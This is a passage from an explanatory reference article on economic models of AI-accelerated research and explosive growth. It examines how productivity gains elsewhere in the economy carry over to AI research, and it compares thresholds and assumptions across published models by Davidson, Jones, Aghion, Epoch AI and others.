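An explosion requires AI to do more than 31 per cent of general research with full transfer, and more than 62 per cent with half transfer. With quarter transfer the requirement is 124 per cent, so there is no explosion even if AI does all general research. The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of automation in software research.

| Share of software research done by AI | Share of general research needed with full transfer | With half transfer | With quarter transfer |
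|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | impossible | impossible |
| 90% | 31% | 62% | impossible |
| 95% | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| 99% | 3% | 6% | 12% |

The size of phi matters most when software research is nearly self-sustaining but still needs some help. At 80 per cent automation, even half transfer is too weak. At 99 per cent, quarter transfer is enough if AI also does an eighth of general research. At 100 per cent, software's remaining beta is zero, and any positive phi combined with any automation of general research would eventually cause an explosion. (If lambda is 0.5 and the betas are halved to match, the shares in the table fall by half, for the reason given in the first example.)

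Current AI systems seem to be below the top row. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. They stress that both figures are very uncertain, and note that the gain has been increasing.

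A gain of 9 per cent is about 60 per cent of what the loop needs, roughly the same as 60 per cent automation in the second example. Phi times the automated share of general research would then have to exceed 0.4 × 3.1, or 1.24. Even with full transfer and complete automation of general research, that product would be only 1, which would not be enough while hardware stayed fixed.

These results are sensitive to software's own beta. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the return to research, lambda divided by beta, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. With lambda at 1, beta is between 0.53 and 0.83. AI doing 90 per cent of software research would more than offset beta at either end of this range, so software would explode without any help from general productivity. Chan and colleagues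 calculate that if returns stayed this high and nothing else became a bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

Phi matters much more if the return is lower. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put the return at about 0.825 for Stockfish, a chess program, which corresponds to a beta of 1.21. At 90 per cent automation, 0.31 of that would remain. An explosion would then require both full transfer and AI doing about 97 per cent of general research.

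Growth could take decades to explode even when the condition for it holds. In the second example, software growth speeds up only while phi times the growth rate of general productivity exceeds a tenth of the growth rate of software. Software that triples every year grows at a continuous rate of about 110 per cent, so general productivity would have to grow by more than about 11 per cent a year to speed it up with full transfer, and by more than about 22 per cent with half transfer. Erdil and colleagues report that general productivity in the United States grew by an average of 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014.

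A numerical run of the same equations starts at those growth rates, with full transfer and AI doing half of general research from the first day. Software growth falls from 110 to 85 per cent a year over about six years, because general productivity is still growing too slowly to help much. By then general productivity is growing by about 8.5 per cent a year, and software growth starts to rise again. The model reaches infinity after a little over 30 years. With half transfer and everything else the same, software growth never recovers.

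### The published calibration and its thresholds

In Davidson and colleagues' calibration, higher output pays for more chips, and hardware research improves them. Their baseline sets direct spillovers between research sectors to zero, so phi is zero. General research therefore affects AI only by raising output, which buys more computing power to run AI workers.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for non-specialists by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that testing the condition for self-reinforcing growth requires only three kinds of information: labour's current share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. They take the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues' study of research productivity and Ho and colleagues' study of algorithmic progress in language models.

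A simplified derivation, made for this reference, shows how such a condition arises. It treats the AI workforce as the product of software quality, hardware quality and the number of chips. It also assumes that the number of chips grows in proportion to output and that the number of people stays fixed. Growth explodes if a 1 per cent larger AI workforce leads to a further increase of more than 1 per cent:

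f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_Y + f_A × r_A ÷ labour's share of income > 1

The f's are the shares of tasks that AI does in software research, hardware research, production and general research, in that order. Each r is a return to research. The third and fourth terms describe the economic feedback loop. AI workers in production raise output directly, while those in general research raise it by improving technology, and the extra output pays for more chips.

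The calculation uses returns of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research, with labour receiving 60 per cent of income. The four terms then have weights of 1, 5, 1 and 0.54, which total 7.54. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, explosive growth requires a share of 1 ÷ 7.54, or about 13 per cent, the same threshold that Davidson and colleagues publish. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the first two weights total 6 and the threshold is about 17 per cent.

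The simplified version doesn't fully reproduce their model. They report that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final goods production, whereas the weights above give a ratio of five. Hardware research still has a large effect in both versions, because diminishing returns there have been much weaker than in other sectors.

Adding phi to the simplified condition lowers the threshold only slightly. Full transfer from general productivity to AI software adds 0.32 to the sum of the weights, which lowers the threshold from 13.3 to 12.7 per cent. If hardware research also receives full transfer, the threshold falls to 10.6 per cent. Any direct spillover strengthens the loops, but most of their strength in this calculation comes from more and better chips. The second worked example excluded the chip loops, so phi could decide the outcome there.

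Growth can increase a great deal before it becomes explosive. Davidson and colleagues find that the economy's long-run growth rate would double if AI did 8 per cent of tasks, and that growth would become explosive at 13 per cent. In the first example, growth also rose more steeply as the loop got stronger. A loop with a strength of 0.5 multiplies growth by two, and one with a strength of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The same extra spillover therefore has a much larger effect when the other loops are already strong.

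Their best-known result comes from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. The simplified condition helps explain why 5 per cent is enough. Full automation of software research contributes 1 to the sum, which already meets the threshold, and the other sectors add 0.33. With the chess estimate of 0.825 for software's return, the total would still exceed the threshold, at 1.15, but the singularity would probably take longer to arrive.

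Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration and present their results as a statement about what is possible. Like the 13 per cent threshold, the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. They consider these bottlenecks important, but show that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output, and that physical limits on building computers could slow the process.

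### Why phi cannot simply be added to published estimates

The calculation that lowered the threshold to 12.7 per cent added the spillover, phi, but left every return to research unchanged. This is strictly inconsistent, because it counts help from other sectors twice. As with the semiconductor estimate earlier, a return calculated from the growth of technology and research effort already includes that help.

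Suppose two fields each improve by 10 per cent a year while research effort in each grows by 10 per cent a year. Dividing the rate of improvement by the growth in effort gives a return of 1, or a beta of 1 if lambda is 1. Now suppose that each field also benefits from progress in the other, with a spillover of 0.5. A modeller who adds that spillover and keeps beta at 1 will predict growth of 20 per cent a year in both fields, twice the growth in the data. To match the data, beta has to rise to 1.5, which lowers the return to each field's own research to 0.67.

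Erdil and colleagues say an estimate of this kind can miss influences such as spillovers from neighbouring fields, better equipment and, for software, more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include computing in their measure of research effort, which removes part of the problem. But their formula for the return to research has no term for outside knowledge, so any help from general productivity would still count as a return to AI research.

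The size of the error depends on how fast the sector providing the spillover grows. The error is even smaller for AI software than for semiconductors. Full transfer from general productivity would raise beta for AI software only from 1 to about 1.01.

The error can also be large in the other direction. American research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, according to Erdil and colleagues, and dividing this by productivity growth gives a beta of about 3.7 for general research. Suppose those growth rates continued while AI software tripled every year and passed on a tenth of its gains. Software would then add about 11 percentage points a year to the growth of research effort, and beta would have to be about 11.5 to explain why productivity had not grown faster. In the two-sector model with full transfer back to software, the loop would then have a strength of less than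 0.01, whereas keeping beta at 3.7 would make it about three times as strong.

A modeller who wants to test different values of phi should therefore recalculate each beta from the same growth data before applying the explosion condition. Estimating phi along with the betas would be better but requires more varied data. Erdil and colleagues found that American productivity and research effort rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations for separating lambda from beta. Adding a third steadily rising series would make them even harder to separate. To identify phi, researchers need periods or places where general productivity changed sharply but AI research effort did not.

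## Why might the transfer be less than full?

A productivity gain elsewhere in the economy may help with only some of the tasks in AI research, or may come from changes that researchers cannot use. AI research also depends on things that may stay the same even as the economy becomes more productive, such as the time an experiment takes.

### Gains that reach only some research tasks

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five to write software and five to run an experiment. Better programming tools make the software work ten times faster. The project now takes five and a half weeks, so the team can finish about 1.8 times as many projects a year. Even if the software took no time to write, the project would take five weeks, so the team could at most double its output. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

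The limit is looser if the team can use more of the inputs that have become cheap and less of the others, for example by writing more elaborate software that gets the same answer from a shorter experiment. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is zero, the team has to use the inputs in fixed proportions. If it is one, each input keeps the same share of total cost however cheap it becomes. Inputs with an elasticity above one are called substitutes, and plenty of one largely makes up for a shortage of the other, while those with an elasticity below one are called complements, and the scarce input increasingly limits what the team can do.

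The following calculation, made for this reference, applies the idea to general productivity. Tasks that account for half of research cost become x times as productive, and the other half do not change. The people and equipment assigned to each task stay the same. Then:

research output = (0.5 × x^k + 0.5)^(1/k), where k = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity of substitution

With an elasticity of 0.5, k is −1 and the formula gives the same result as the ten-week project. As the elasticity approaches one, the formula becomes x^0.5. The last column of the table relaxes one assumption by letting the laboratory move its budget between tasks.

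| Productivity of the tasks that benefit | Research output, elasticity of 1 | Research output, elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.5, budget moved between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.33 times | 1.37 times |
| 10 times | 3.16 times | 1.82 times | 2.31 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times | 3.31 times |
| No limit | No limit | 2 times | 4 times |

A tenfold productivity gain raises research output 3.2-fold if the elasticity is one and 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. With an elasticity of one, a further 1 per cent productivity gain always adds 0.5 per cent to research output. With an elasticity of 0.5, it adds 0.5 per cent at first, but only about 0.09 per cent after the tenfold gain, or 0.24 per cent if the budget can move. If lambda is one, these percentages are values of phi, so with an elasticity of 0.5, a model that holds phi at its initial value would overstate the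 later gains.

This decline would be slow at past rates of growth. At the American average of 1.41 per cent a year, general productivity takes about 50 years to double and more than 160 years to rise tenfold. After the first doubling, the next 1 per cent still adds 0.33 per cent. Phi would fall quickly only if the economy began growing much faster, as models of explosive growth predict.

The last column of the table follows a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who argued with Romer). His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models how much AI could speed up research in any field. It divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget spends it wherever it buys the most progress. A machine's contribution depends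 on how much work it does per dollar, so a cheaper microscope has the same effect as a better one. The limits in the model therefore apply to what a laboratory buys as well as to knowledge it gets for free.

In this model, a 1 per cent gain in machine productivity initially raises the rate of progress by about a third of 1 per cent. That fraction is machines' share of research spending, which Benjamin Jones puts at about one third because American and OECD figures attribute roughly two thirds to labour. Further gains add less and less. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely productive machines would raise the rate of progress only 2.25-fold. If AI did half of the machine tasks and the other machines did not improve, infinitely productive AI would raise it 1.44-fold.

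AI laboratories spend a larger share of their money on machines than most laboratories do. In another calculation made for this reference, the same formula gives a ceiling of 9 instead of 2.25 when the machine share is two thirds.

To support an elasticity of 0.5, Benjamin Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found complements in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it examined, with an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field. That study compared combinations of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that in his own work, his computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. Nobody has a good measure of how fast economics advances, but the gap is large enough to count against a high elasticity. Jones expects the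 limits to be much weaker in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where the work is nearly all thinking. AI research is partly software design, but its experiments need a lot of computing.

### Productivity growth without new knowledge

Measured productivity can rise without any new discoveries. For example, a supermarket chain might move staff from its worst branches to busier ones, a factory might grow large enough to use its machines all day, or a badly run company might get a competent manager.

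In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Erdil and Barnett estimate how much productivity growth comes from research. They cite US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that productivity grew about 0.8 percentage points a year between 1988 and 2022, with about 0.2 points credited to privately funded research and development. They add a similar amount for publicly funded research, based on a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, which brings research's share to about half. They attribute much of the rest to better management, the spread of existing knowledge, and learning-by-doing (getting better at a job through practice).

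If gains from research carried over fully to AI and other gains did not carry over at all, phi would be about 0.5. If only gains from private research carried over, it would be about 0.25. These values are illustrations made for this reference, based on figures that Erdil and Barnett use to study where AI will create the most economic value. They argue that this value will come mainly from automating ordinary jobs, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research. They do not estimate how much AI researchers gain from productivity growth elsewhere.

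Whether a gain came from research is also a poor guide to whether AI researchers can use it. A new crop variety comes from research but is of little use to them. Learning-by-doing in a chip factory doesn't count as research, but it makes chips cheaper. Better ways of managing large engineering projects might help an AI company directly. The share of growth due to research could therefore be higher or lower than phi.

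Economists also disagree about that share. In their study of research productivity, Bloom and colleagues assume that all productivity growth comes from research. Erdil and Barnett call this assumption unsupported. They accept that official figures might miss some of the benefits of research, but they doubt that research could explain most productivity growth, because productivity varies between places and periods for so many other reasons.

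Other parts of their argument suggest that AI research will depend heavily on the wider economy. They expect AI to speed up science mainly by automating work outside research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. They also think a shortage of chips would eventually limit progress in AI software. AI could speed up chip production, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that supply that chain. AI laboratories would get those benefits mostly through purchases, which phi does not include.

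The argument from the composition of productivity growth is strongest as a reason not to use one phi for every kind of growth. A 1 per cent gain from better computer networks could help AI researchers far more than a 1 per cent gain from reorganising supermarkets. A phi estimated from twentieth-century data might not suit an economy where most growth came from automating office work.

### Inputs that do not speed up

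Some research inputs are hard to increase at any price. If an experiment has to run for two months before anyone can choose the next one, a team can run at most six in sequence each year. A richer economy could pay for more experiments in parallel, but each one would still take two months.

Exceptional researchers are also scarce. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticises the standard ideas production function for treating research effort as a single quantity. The function implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. If he is right, general productivity growth will not relieve the shortage of exceptional researchers, and laboratories will have to pay them more because of the wage offset.

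Construction delays postpone a gain without necessarily reducing it. A data centre that takes two years to build may eventually deliver the full gain its owners hoped for. But if AI software improves threefold every year, it will be nine times better by the time the data centre is finished, so the extra computing may arrive too late to affect a fast acceleration.

Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that economic models often overlook how much faster AI can expand than physical capital and labour. They say macroeconomists usually treat AI as one more kind of capital, while forecasts based on computing trends apply the pace of progress in computing to the whole economy. Their own model therefore separates work that needs intelligence from work that needs physical action.

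For AI research, the most important constraint may be computing power for experiments. Suppose outside knowledge makes AI researchers twice as effective, but they get no additional chips. Discovery will speed up considerably if researchers and computing are substitutes, but if they are strong complements, the researchers will have more ideas than they can test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether computing and staff are substitutes in AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. If companies buy much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to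 pay, the two inputs are substitutes.

The answer depended on how they measured computing. When they used the raw amount, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes. It was −0.10 when they used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make the inputs perfect complements.

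The results conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to pay. A given amount of computing became much cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect with substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as though they could not do without them.

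Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Holding the ratio fixed, whatever its value, makes the number of large experiments in the data constant by construction, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is doubtful because adding the size of the largest models to the analysis completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right measure.

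In an online comment, Whitfill agreed that the elasticity might also fall over time from above one to below one, which could end an acceleration already under way.

Even small differences in the elasticity matter when it is below one. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Erdil and Barnett say this would stop a purely software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls limited computing one of the strongest objections to such an acceleration. In one of the note's illustrations, which uses an elasticity equivalent to 0.83, unlimited AI researchers with today's computing would make software progress about 30 times faster.

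The formula for the half-and-half example gives similar figures, with a ceiling of 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, about 5 at 0.7, and 32 at 0.83. Whitfill and Wu's data are far too imprecise to distinguish 0.7 from 0.83, yet the ceiling is about six times as high at 0.83.

### Can automation keep moving the bottleneck?

These ceilings all assume that the set of tasks left behind is fixed. If AI takes over those tasks one by one, the ceilings rise. In Benjamin Jones's model, again with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive machines could raise the rate of progress fourfold if they took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, and 225-fold if they took over 90 per cent. He concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

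As Davidson and colleagues showed, fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks, and Tadepalli works out how fast that is for AI research alone, with the number of people and chips fixed. His first condition is:

lambda × m > (1 − elasticity of substitution) × beta

Here m is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks when AI technology improves by 1 per cent. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61. With lambda and beta both equal to one, m must exceed 0.39, so each doubling of AI technology has to remove about a quarter of the remaining human-only tasks.

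AI also has to become more efficient, doing more research work with the same chips. Otherwise each newly automated task takes computing power away from the others. Tadepalli's second condition is that lambda times the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology exceeds beta.

He tests the first condition with measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time. Their length, measured as the time a skilled person would need, has doubled every four to seven months. He converts each condition into a ratio that has to exceed one. The ratio is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are so uncertain that either condition could fail, and AI progress explodes in 49 per cent of his simulations. The model leaves out computing for experiments, so that percentage would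 probably be lower if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate were right.

The reply from automation does less for phi than it does for explosive growth. When better AI software takes over a research task, the gain comes from AI itself and belongs in the automated share, f. For phi to stay high, progress in the rest of the economy has to reach more and more research tasks. In the half-and-half example with an elasticity of 0.5, the share of tasks left out would have to fall from 50 to about 9 per cent during a tenfold productivity gain to keep phi at 0.5. After a hundredfold gain it would have to be about 1 per cent. (This is also a calculation for this reference, with lambda at one and the inputs to each task fixed.)

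General-purpose tools might widen the set of tasks in this way. Scientists first used computers mainly for arithmetic, and later for searching the literature, controlling instruments and writing papers. Outside knowledge could also relieve the shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu note that if a company could predict how its largest models would behave from experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many experiments. If a statistician in another field found a better way to make such predictions, that would be the kind of spillover phi measures.

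Erdil and Barnett point out that software libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. They wrote when GPT-4.5 was a current model, so their evidence predates the gains from coding agents that Cunningham and colleagues describe. New tools can also create new work for people. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on Benjamin Jones's paper, gives the example of particle physics, where computers transformed some of the most important tasks but people still do a large share of the research.

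## What do models of AI progress assume about the transfer?

Every model of AI progress makes an assumption about how productivity gains in the rest of the economy affect AI research, even if only by leaving the link out. Growth economists often use one stock of ideas for all research, which automatically links AI research to the rest of the economy. Forecasters who study AI software tend to treat the rest of the economy as fixed. In other models, the economy provides AI research with money but no knowledge.

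### One stock of ideas for the whole economy

Aghion and colleagues begin with an economy in which the same ideas raise output and help researchers:

output = A × labour

new ideas per year = A^(1 − beta) × research effort

Research effort combines researchers with machines, and AI appears only as the share of research tasks that machines do. The economists choose how that share changes over time instead of modeling the invention of better AI, so the equations contain no phi. General productivity affects research directly through the exponent 1 − beta, and the chapter leaves the value of beta open. The transfer is full if beta is zero, as Romer assumed, and partial if beta is between zero and one.

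If beta is above one, the exponent is negative. With the earlier beta of 3.1 for American research, 1 per cent more ideas would lower the number of new ideas per year by about 2.1 per cent. The exponent also includes the effect of easy ideas running out, so a negative value doesn't mean that progress in one field harms researchers in another.

Models with a single stock of ideas also leave out differences between industries. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Baslandze on the spread of information technology, which found that high-tech industries rely heavily on knowledge from other fields while textile makers use little of it. They expect the same to apply to AI, but their growth equations give every field the same access to ideas.

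Higher general productivity also lets the economy build more research machines, and how much these help depends on how easily they can replace researchers. If machines and researchers are complements and the automated share of research tasks stays fixed, researchers eventually become so scarce relative to machines that extra machines add almost nothing. If they are substitutes, machines alone can drive research, and growth explodes under fairly general conditions even if AI never takes over another task. Aghion and colleagues give this explosive growth as one reason to treat complements as the natural case.

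They also work out a case between these two, with an elasticity of substitution of one and a fixed number of researchers. Growth explodes if:

automated share of research × effect of ideas on output > beta × share of production tasks that people do

The effect of ideas on output is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent. Suppose machines do half of all tasks in both production and research, and beta is 0.5. Growth then explodes if the effect is above 0.5, so a singularity doesn't require full automation. (In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the last step of the proof as wrong and credits Trammell with a correct one.)

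Whether growth explodes depends heavily on beta. In a calculation made for this reference, people do 60 per cent of production tasks and 1 per cent more ideas raises output by 1 per cent. If beta is 1, growth explodes once machines do more than 60 per cent of research. If beta is 3.1, they would have to do more than 186 per cent, which is impossible. Only beta affects the direct transfer in this model, so a modeller can't make outside knowledge more useful without weakening diminishing returns.

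### Productivity growth as better machines

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti divide general productivity into parts, which matters because research may benefit from only some of them. In their model, machines and people can improve at different rates at each task, and a separate term covers everything else, such as better product quality. Firms switch a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper.

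Using US data for the past 70 years, they find that the productivity of machines grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the other two parts combined. They also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have had essentially no productivity growth between 1950 and 2023, even if existing machines had kept improving.

If most productivity growth comes from better machines, the transfer to research depends on how much of the research is done by machines. A calculation made for this reference assumes that all productivity growth comes from better machines, that machines account for 40 per cent of costs in the economy, and that laboratories use the same machines as everyone else. It keeps the number of machines and researchers fixed and sets lambda at one. Machines then have to become 2.5 per cent better for general productivity to rise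 by 1 per cent. That improvement raises discovery by 0.83 per cent in a laboratory where machines are a third of costs, and by 1.67 per cent where they are two thirds.

Full transfer is therefore not an upper limit. But the calculation errs on the high side, because some gains in general productivity, such as those from better tractors, do nothing for an AI laboratory. Whether the gain counts toward phi also depends on how economists measure research inputs, as with cheaper chips.

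Jones and Tonetti also use their framework to forecast growth, assuming that new ideas make machines and people more productive and that machines gradually take over tasks in research as well as in production. The tasks are complements, so the tasks still done by people limit the gains from automating the rest. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

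In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, income eventually becomes infinite. In another, people always have to do a small set of tasks, and growth ends up very slow. Output per person is very similar in both for the first 75 years, so the last few bottlenecks matter little for forecasts of the next few decades. They call their draft very preliminary and expect the numbers to change. They are least confident in their estimates of how many tasks firms had automated at each date, which they got by asking ChatGPT.

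### Models that hold the outside economy fixed

To study whether AI could accelerate by itself, a modeller has to separate it from other technology. Aghion and colleagues do this in a short example with separate productivity levels for cognitive and physical tasks. AI improves its own cognitive productivity at a rate that depends only on its current level. Cognitive productivity also speeds up research on physical tasks. Physical productivity doesn't help cognitive research, so phi is zero, and additional machines don't help either.

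The missing link makes no difference to whether growth explodes if AI can already accelerate on its own, but it could be decisive if AI falls slightly short. Suppose 1 per cent more cognitive productivity lowers its own growth rate by 0.2 per cent and speeds up discovery in physical tasks by 0.5 per cent. With phi at zero and inputs fixed, growth fades. By the two-sector rule given earlier, growth would explode if phi were above 0.4. (This calculation, made for this reference, uses a beta of one for physical tasks, because existing physical technology neither helps nor hinders further discovery in the example.)

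Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, leave out physical technology altogether. They start from the moment when AI takes over all research at an AI company, with 30 AI systems replacing each researcher and each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their equations are:

new AI software per year = constant × R^lambda × S^(1 − beta)

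R = (AI research labour)^alpha × (computing for experiments)^(1 − alpha)

The model assumes that AI research labour grows in proportion to software, S, while computing stays constant. Alpha measures how heavily research depends on labour rather than experiments. The equation has no term for general productivity, so phi, the share of economy-wide productivity gains that carries over to AI research, is zero. Because computing is held constant, economic growth can't speed up research by supplying more computers either.

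Progress accelerates if lambda × alpha ÷ beta is above one. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of this ratio is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In their model, the ratio falls as software approaches its maximum efficiency, so the acceleration eventually ends. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that AI software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten years into less than one. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

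Adding phi would barely affect such a fast acceleration. In their median case, full automation makes software progress eight times as fast at first, which shortens its doubling time from three months to about 11 days. A calculation made for this reference keeps that initial speed but lowers the ratio to 0.8, so that progress then slows down. Even with full transfer, general productivity would have to grow more than fivefold in a year to prevent the slowdown. Its average American growth of 1.41 per cent a year would offset less than 1 per cent of the slowdown.

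The outside economy matters much more for estimating the ratio. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, then raise it to 4 because better training methods and later refinements also make AI more capable. They cut it to 1.7 because past researchers had growing computing power, which let them run more experiments and find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns that get worse over time.

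They estimate that growth in computing accounts for more than half of the apparent return to AI research. None of their adjustments removes the help researchers got from free knowledge in other fields. As with semiconductors, the correction for general productivity would be tiny. With lambda at one and full transfer, the original 1.4 would become about 1.37.

Chan and colleagues study a similar software loop, which accelerates after full automation if the return to research, lambda divided by beta, is above one. They focus on software because companies can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

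General productivity is not part of this loop. The outside world appears mainly as a possible limit on computing and data. For example, Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In their scenario where AI progress becomes ten times faster, the change takes about 18 months. General productivity would grow by about 2 per cent in that time if it kept to its past American rate. Full transfer would therefore add only about 2 per cent to the rate of discovery, so leaving it out is reasonable for this scenario but not for one that takes decades.

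### An economy that pays for AI research

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) connects AI to the economy through investment. Money spent on AI buys chips, chip factories and data centres, and pays for research on hardware and software. This spending increases "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more of the tasks people do now. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

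Epoch AI left out productivity growth from sources other than AI, for simplicity and to keep the computation manageable, so phi would have no outside growth to apply to. Adding such growth would probably speed up AI research in the model even with phi at zero, because the economy would have more to invest.

The size of that effect would depend on the rest of the model. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest by weighing consumption now against consumption later, so AI spending need not rise in proportion to output. Adjustment costs also make it expensive to expand the stock of computers and other capital quickly. A positive phi would produce more discoveries for the same spending. The omission should matter most in scenarios where AI automates work slowly, because ordinary productivity growth is small compared with the effects of rapid automation.

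*GATE* has an optional setting for research spillovers, but these are different from phi. Suppose a research project costs an AI company $10 million and earns it $8 million, while other companies gain $6 million from the results. The project is worth doing for society, but the company would lose money on it. Economists call the gain to others a positive externality, and expect companies that ignore it to do too little research.

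With the setting on, the planner ignores a share of the benefit of AI research, chosen by the user, and invests less, as a company would. Raising that share slows AI progress by reducing spending, whereas a higher phi would speed it up by making the same spending more productive. The setting can't represent knowledge that AI researchers get from the rest of the economy.

### The loop from algorithms to capabilities and back

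Cunningham and colleagues model both the software loop and the economic loops, so their equations can be used to compare the two. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if staff, computing and other outside inputs stay the same. They distinguish algorithms from capabilities, which are what AI systems can do. Capabilities depend on the algorithms and the computing used for training.

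In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help find still better algorithms. Its strength is the product of the two elasticities. Existing algorithms also affect further discovery directly, through the usual exponent 1 − beta. An acceleration sustains itself if:

(1 − beta) + effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on AI discovery > 1

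To calibrate this condition, Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by the same amount does too. The condition therefore requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, the threshold given earlier. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15 per cent.

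They estimate the actual gain from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain.

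The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain and could be higher or lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows faster than algorithms improve, each point has to add more than 15 per cent. But one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, a calculation made for this reference puts the threshold at about 7 per cent, which a 9 per cent gain would exceed. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

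Even an acceleration that passes the threshold might not last. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the training process, and some of those parts have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. AI might also get much better at finding algorithms without becoming more useful for other work. The core loop would then speed up while the economy hardly changed, leaving little productivity gain to carry back to AI research.

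Many past improvements in algorithms worked best with large amounts of computing. If companies stopped adding computers, better algorithms might improve AI capabilities only a little. Faster software progress could therefore still depend on how much computing the economy can supply.

### The loops through output

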